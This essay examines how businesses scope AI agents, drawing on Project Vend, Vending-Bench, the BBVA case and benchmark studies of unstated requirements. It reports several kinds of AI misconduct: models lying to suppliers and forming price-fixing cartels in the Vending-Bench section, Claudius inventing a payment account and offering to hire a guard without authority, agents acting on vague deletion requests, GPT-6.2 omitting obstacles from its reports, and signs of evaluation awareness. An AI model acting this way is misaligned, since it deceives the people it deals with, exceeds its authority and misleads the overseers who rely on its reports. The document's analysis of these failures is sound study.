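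Anthropic and OpenAI both advise developers to define measurable success criteria and build evals before spending much time on prompt wording. The advice is sound, but a customer must first work out what success means, and both companies now sell help with that.

### Engineers placed with the customer

In May 2026, OpenAI launched the OpenAI Deployment Company with more than $4 billion of investment (OpenAI, 2026). It also agreed to buy Tomoro, a consulting firm with about 150 engineers and deployment specialists. Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026) reports that a second purchase brought the number of "forward deployed engineers", who work inside customers' organizations, into the hundreds. The same month, Anthropic announced a similar venture for mid-sized companies with Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs. Fortune (2026) reports that the venture has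 about $1.5 billion in committed capital and will compete directly with the largest consulting firms.

An OpenAI engagement typically begins by studying where AI could create the most value. The customer's leaders and operating teams then help choose a few workflows, and the engineers design, build, test and deploy the systems. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) gives the example of a network of medical practices, where engineers would work with clinicians and IT staff to build tools for documentation, coding and insurance approvals.

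This arrangement could solve a problem Weave's developers had, since executives who pay for outside engineers are likely to make their staff available. But the opening study looks for places to use AI, and the company conducting it has a model to sell. If a practice loses most of its time to one insurer's badly designed form, the best solution may be to call the insurer. Neither announcement specifies who writes the eval or what the customer pays if the system fails it.

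The laboratories also want to reuse what they build. OpenAI's job advertisement *Technical Deployment Lead, Forward Deployed Engineering (FDE)* describes turning what engineers learn from customers into "repeatable patterns" and products. Anthropic's *Building Commerce Agents with Claude* offers a blueprint, including guardrails, that should get a shopping agent running in days. Reuse makes agents cheaper, but a customer who adopts a ready-made guardrail accepts someone else's judgment about what the agent may do, much as hospitals accepted Epic's definition of sepsis.

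### A credit-risk tool at BBVA

Staff at the Spanish bank BBVA had spent months building a tool to analyze credit risk when an OpenAI engineer proposed a new design, in which some agents evaluate the output of others. The tool's accuracy then rose from less than 60% to 80%, according to Fran Martínez López, who leads the transformation of the bank's risk work. Zhao (赵) relays this account in *全力推动企业部署AI！*, a Chinese article based on Wall Street Journal reporting.

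The bank's case shows part of the path from goal to evaluation. The bank wanted help with credit analysis, the team chose accuracy as its success metric, and the new design built a form of evaluation into the tool. The redesign cut errors from more than 40 in every 100 cases to 20.

It is unclear what counted as accurate. A score of 80% would be poor if the tool was copying figures from a borrower's accounts, but if it was matching the judgment of senior analysts, 80% might be close to how often two analysts agree. It is also unclear from the account whether BBVA set a required score in advance or what the remaining errors would cost. BBVA is a founding partner of OpenAI's deployment business, so both sides had reason to present the project as a success.

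### A shop in Anthropic's office

Anthropic has published a much fuller account of an agent that failed. For about a month in spring 2025, its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Anthropic nicknamed the agent Claudius. Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, helped run the experiment and stocked the shop.

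Anthropic's *Project Vend* reproduces part of the system prompt, which instructed the agent to "generate profits" by stocking popular products from wholesalers and warned that the agent would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The prompt also included the machine's capacity and the hourly fee for human labor. The excerpt has no rule about discounts, minimum margins or checking costs before quoting a price. The agent could search the web, keep notes, email Andon Labs, chat with customers on Slack and change prices.

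Claudius found suppliers for unusual requests and refused orders for harmful items, but it ran the shop poorly. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a refrigerator where employees could take the same drink for free. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account it had invented.

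The shop lost money over the month. Its costliest mistake began when an employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke. Others then asked for cubes too, and the agent bought many of them and priced them below cost. It also let customers talk it into discounts and free items. It offered 25% off to Anthropic employees, who made up about 99% of its customers. On an item that costs $8 and sells for $10, that discount would turn a $2 profit into a 50-cent loss. When an employee questioned the offer, the agent agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it brought them back within days.

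Some of these failures point to the instructions or tools, and others to the model.

| Failure | What the setup lacked | What points to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Discounts and gifts | A rule on who could have them, and a minimum margin | The agent resumed discounts after announcing their end |
| Cubes sold below cost | A record of purchase costs beside each price | The agent quoted prices without research it could have done |
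| Invented payment account | A fixed payment link | The agent made up a fact |
| Ignored $100 offer | Nothing obvious | The order plainly served the stated goal |

The objective was sound, because Anthropic wanted a profitable shop and asked for profit. But the prompt left out the routine rules that an experienced shopkeeper follows without being told. Anthropic also suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. If so, that willingness worked against the written objective, and a better description of profit would not have been enough.

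### Procedures, a second agent and a partial recovery

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, which used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, with revised instructions and better tools. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, compare suppliers in a web browser, and collect payment before ordering. The prompt also required it to research the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. This raised prices and lengthened waits, but Anthropic ranks it among the most effective changes. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

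Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions over the same period, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Its employees were also getting tired of asking for discounts. Running the old model with the new procedure, and the new model with the old prompt, would help separate the effects.

Anthropic also added a second agent, named Seymour Cash, as chief executive to set targets and stop the giveaways. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. But Seymour tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which also gave up revenue, so the fall in discounts alone overstated the improvement. Seymour denied more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many.

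One of Seymour's messages set a quarterly revenue target of $15,000, although the shop's original goal was profit. Selling an item for $3 that cost the shop $4 would count toward that target, though the same message prohibited margins below 50%. Seymour also made a subtraction error, giving the remaining gap as $12,287.25 instead of $12,350.80. Anthropic thinks the shop may have started making money in spite of Seymour, its chief executive, which ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. BBVA's checking agents carry a similar risk, since a checker can't catch mistakes that it would make itself.

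Several of the remaining problems involved limits that nobody had mentioned. The two agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for delivery in January, which a 1958 US law forbids. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius offered an employee work as a security guard at $10 an hour. That was below California's minimum wage, and Claudius had no authority to hire anyone. Many human managers would also have missed the onion law, but most would have known they couldn't hire a guard.

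Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal reporters try both the old and new setups. They persuaded the agent to give away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). Because the reporters were trying to break the agent, this was a good test of whether persuasion could overcome its instructions, though it is a poor guide to how ordinary customers behave.

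A written rule can also fail because the agent loses track of it. In 2026, Andon Labs had an agent called Luna managing a real store in San Francisco. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after being reminded of the lateness policy it had written. Better wording would not have helped. By September, the store was losing money, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), though an unappealing selection of goods may explain the losses just as well as any flaw in the agent's instructions.

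### Simulated shops and "whatever it takes"

Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model manages a vending machine business for a year. The current version includes suppliers who try to exploit the model, and a model's score is its average over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model is told to "Do whatever it takes to maximize your bank account balance" after a year of operation.

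In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $8,017, ahead of Gemini 3 with $5,478 and GPT-5.2 with $3,591, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. It got there partly through dishonesty, such as telling a supplier about cheaper quotes it had made up, according to Inc. In a version where models compete, it organized a price-fixing cartel.

Later models behaved differently under the same kind of goal. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) relays a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that Opus 4.7 again lied to suppliers and denied refunds, but GPT-5.5 beat it with clean tactics. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports less price-fixing, no sign of the earlier deception, and a lower score. Deception reappears in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, which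 describes a false claim to a supplier, as well as price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations.

Claude Opus 5 reached a record average balance of $11,182 in a competitive simulation, but it invented supplier bids and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* adds that it broke 11 agreements with rivals. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had done this first, by persuading the others to accept a minimum price and then undercutting them.

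The instruction contributed to this conduct but can't fully explain it. "Whatever it takes" sets no limits, and the score counts only money, so refusing a refund raises the score unless the simulated customer takes business elsewhere. A real owner would also care about fines and lost suppliers. But GPT-5.5 won without cheating, so the instruction did not make deception necessary. Rerunning the same models with one added sentence that forbids lying and illegal agreements would show how much of the behavior came from the missing limit.

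These are also simulations, and the models apparently identified them as such. A cartel in a game harms nobody, so a model might act differently in a real business. The comparison with Claudius is still useful because it and the Vending-Bench models all had to make money, yet Claudius gave its stock away and some of the later models cheated their suppliers. An instruction to earn a profit specifies very little about how to treat customers and suppliers, and each model filled that gap differently.

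### What prompts leave out

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how well models fill such gaps when explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. For each task, they collected 20 plausible requirements from existing prompts, brainstorming and errors in models' answers. A travel adviser, for example, should warn about the weather and mention visas. The researchers then wrote prompts that each stated ten of the requirements, and checked the answers against all 20.

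In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. In the other 59%, the model may still have met the requirement often, but not that consistently. Models did best on format requirements (70.7%), such as opening with a summary, and worst on conditional ones (22.9%), such as a warning that applies only to some trips. Developers can also easily miss conditional requirements, because a handful of test conversations may never trigger them.

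Stronger models met somewhat more of the unstated requirements. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, met the threshold for 44.7% of them, compared with about 37% for Meta's Llama 3.3. But updates could also make models worse. Between versions within a model family, compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly twice the rate for stated ones. Between two versions of GPT-4o released three months apart, answers became 48% less likely to be easy to skim. Vending-Bench shows a similar pattern with higher stakes, since a company that never wrote "do not lie to suppliers" could have gained and lost honest negotiation as it moved from one Claude model to the next.

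Models followed requirements less reliably when the prompt listed many of them. They met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt, but GPT-4o averaged 85.0% when the prompt contained 19. If failures were independent, the chance of meeting all 19 would be at most about 5% (0.85¹⁹). Yang and colleagues got better results from software that tested which requirements a model already met by default and left some of those out, which made prompts more than 40% shorter. A team using this method still has to keep the full list and test it after each model update, because the new model may have different defaults.

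These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones probably handle 19 requirements more easily. The study also used prompts the researchers had constructed. It checked written answers, and an agent that acts on a wrong guess can do more damage than a wrong answer on the page.

### When the agent can act

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on 48 computer tasks. Each model ran in four harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its context. Every task had a complete version and six others in which the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. The table shows some results from the 20,160 runs.

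| What the agent received | Finished the task | Obeyed all the rules | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete instructions | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| No clear goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Missing context, such as which data source to use | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Unstated constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

A missing goal is fairly easy to notice because the work usually stops. Some of the agents without a goal sensibly asked for information but got no answer. A missing constraint is harder to notice because the agents finished as many tasks as before, while breaking rules in nearly every run. An eval that checked only task completion would have missed these violations.

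The researchers judged agents by rules they had removed from the instructions, and supplied tools that made those rules easy to break. A new employee might also open a confidential file that nobody had marked as off-limits. The 4.7% shows that these agents did not guess the rules, and perhaps could not have, but it does not show disobedience.

The agents also didn't ask questions often. Huang and colleagues estimated that, when constraints were unstated, giving complete instructions to every agent that asked a question would have raised the share of runs that obeyed the rules to only 9.4%. Agents have little reason to ask about a rule when nothing suggests that it exists.

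*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem in routine maintenance work, such as deleting old files or rolling back a software release. The researchers wrote 32 versions of each of 69 instructions and had agents carry them out without human approval. When an instruction named the exact object to change, 67.9% of the runs in which the agent acted had the intended effect and no other. When the reference was vague, such as "the old one", only 8.6% did. The agents acted almost as often when a mistake would affect a shared production system (64.0%) as when the damage would be contained (65.5%).

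Across the five combinations of model and software, agents changed the wrong thing or went too far in 27% to 46% of all runs. The paper's abstract gives 55.8% to 67.8% because it counts only the runs in which the agent acted. Several of the models were small and dated, so current ones may do better. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked a question in about 40% of runs, while DeepSeek V4 did so in fewer than 2%.

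### Whether better models make scoping less important

People rarely state everything they mean, and models have become good at working out the rest. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) tested this with a building task and reports that every model could interpret incomplete instructions sensibly without examples. Yang and colleagues found that models met 65.2% of the requirements taken from developers' prompts without being told them, so much of what developers write may be unnecessary.

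The strongest models of late 2026 no longer make many of the mistakes that came from a lack of ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose goals players must discover without instructions. But players get feedback on whether a guess was right, whereas a model that misjudges a company's unwritten rule about who may approve a refund gets none until somebody complains. The building experiment found a similar limit, in that models still leaned toward the interpretation that seemed most plausible in context even when the speaker meant the words literally.

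OpenAI's tests suggest that wording still matters for newer models. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. For example, an agent might add up sales from 12 branches that each sold $50,000, but be missing one branch's file. If it reports $550,000 without mentioning the gap, a manager will think sales were 8% lower than they were. Adding instructions to OpenAI's coding agent substantially reduced these omissions, which is direct evidence that a capable model sometimes needs to be told something most employers would consider obvious.

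Models' awareness of testing makes evals less reliable as specifications. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in November 2026, reported more signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated. If an agent behaves better during a test than at work, a buyer who accepts it based on that test will overestimate how well it behaves at work, however carefully the team chose the examples.

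Companies also delegate more when agents are more capable. Suppose an assistant drafts 100 refunds a week and misreads the policy in 5% of them, but an employee catches four of the five mistakes, so one wrong refund goes out. A better agent misreads the policy only 1% of the time, so the company lets it issue 2,000 refunds a week by itself, and 20 wrong ones go out. Keeping an employee in the process may not restore the old safeguard. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission requests.

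Both views are right about different parts of a prompt. A capable model can usually infer tone, format and the ordinary steps of a task, so detailed instructions on those are becoming less useful. It can't infer facts known only inside the organization, such as which records are confidential, which of two goals comes first, or how much it may spend. As agents gain authority, companies should put less scoping effort into describing the work and more into stating the agent's limits and what it must report.

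The most important limits may belong outside the prompt, because a customer can argue with an agent about its instructions. Even in the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic gave Claudius no way to pay suppliers directly. Claudius could agree to buy anything, but a person had to make the purchase.
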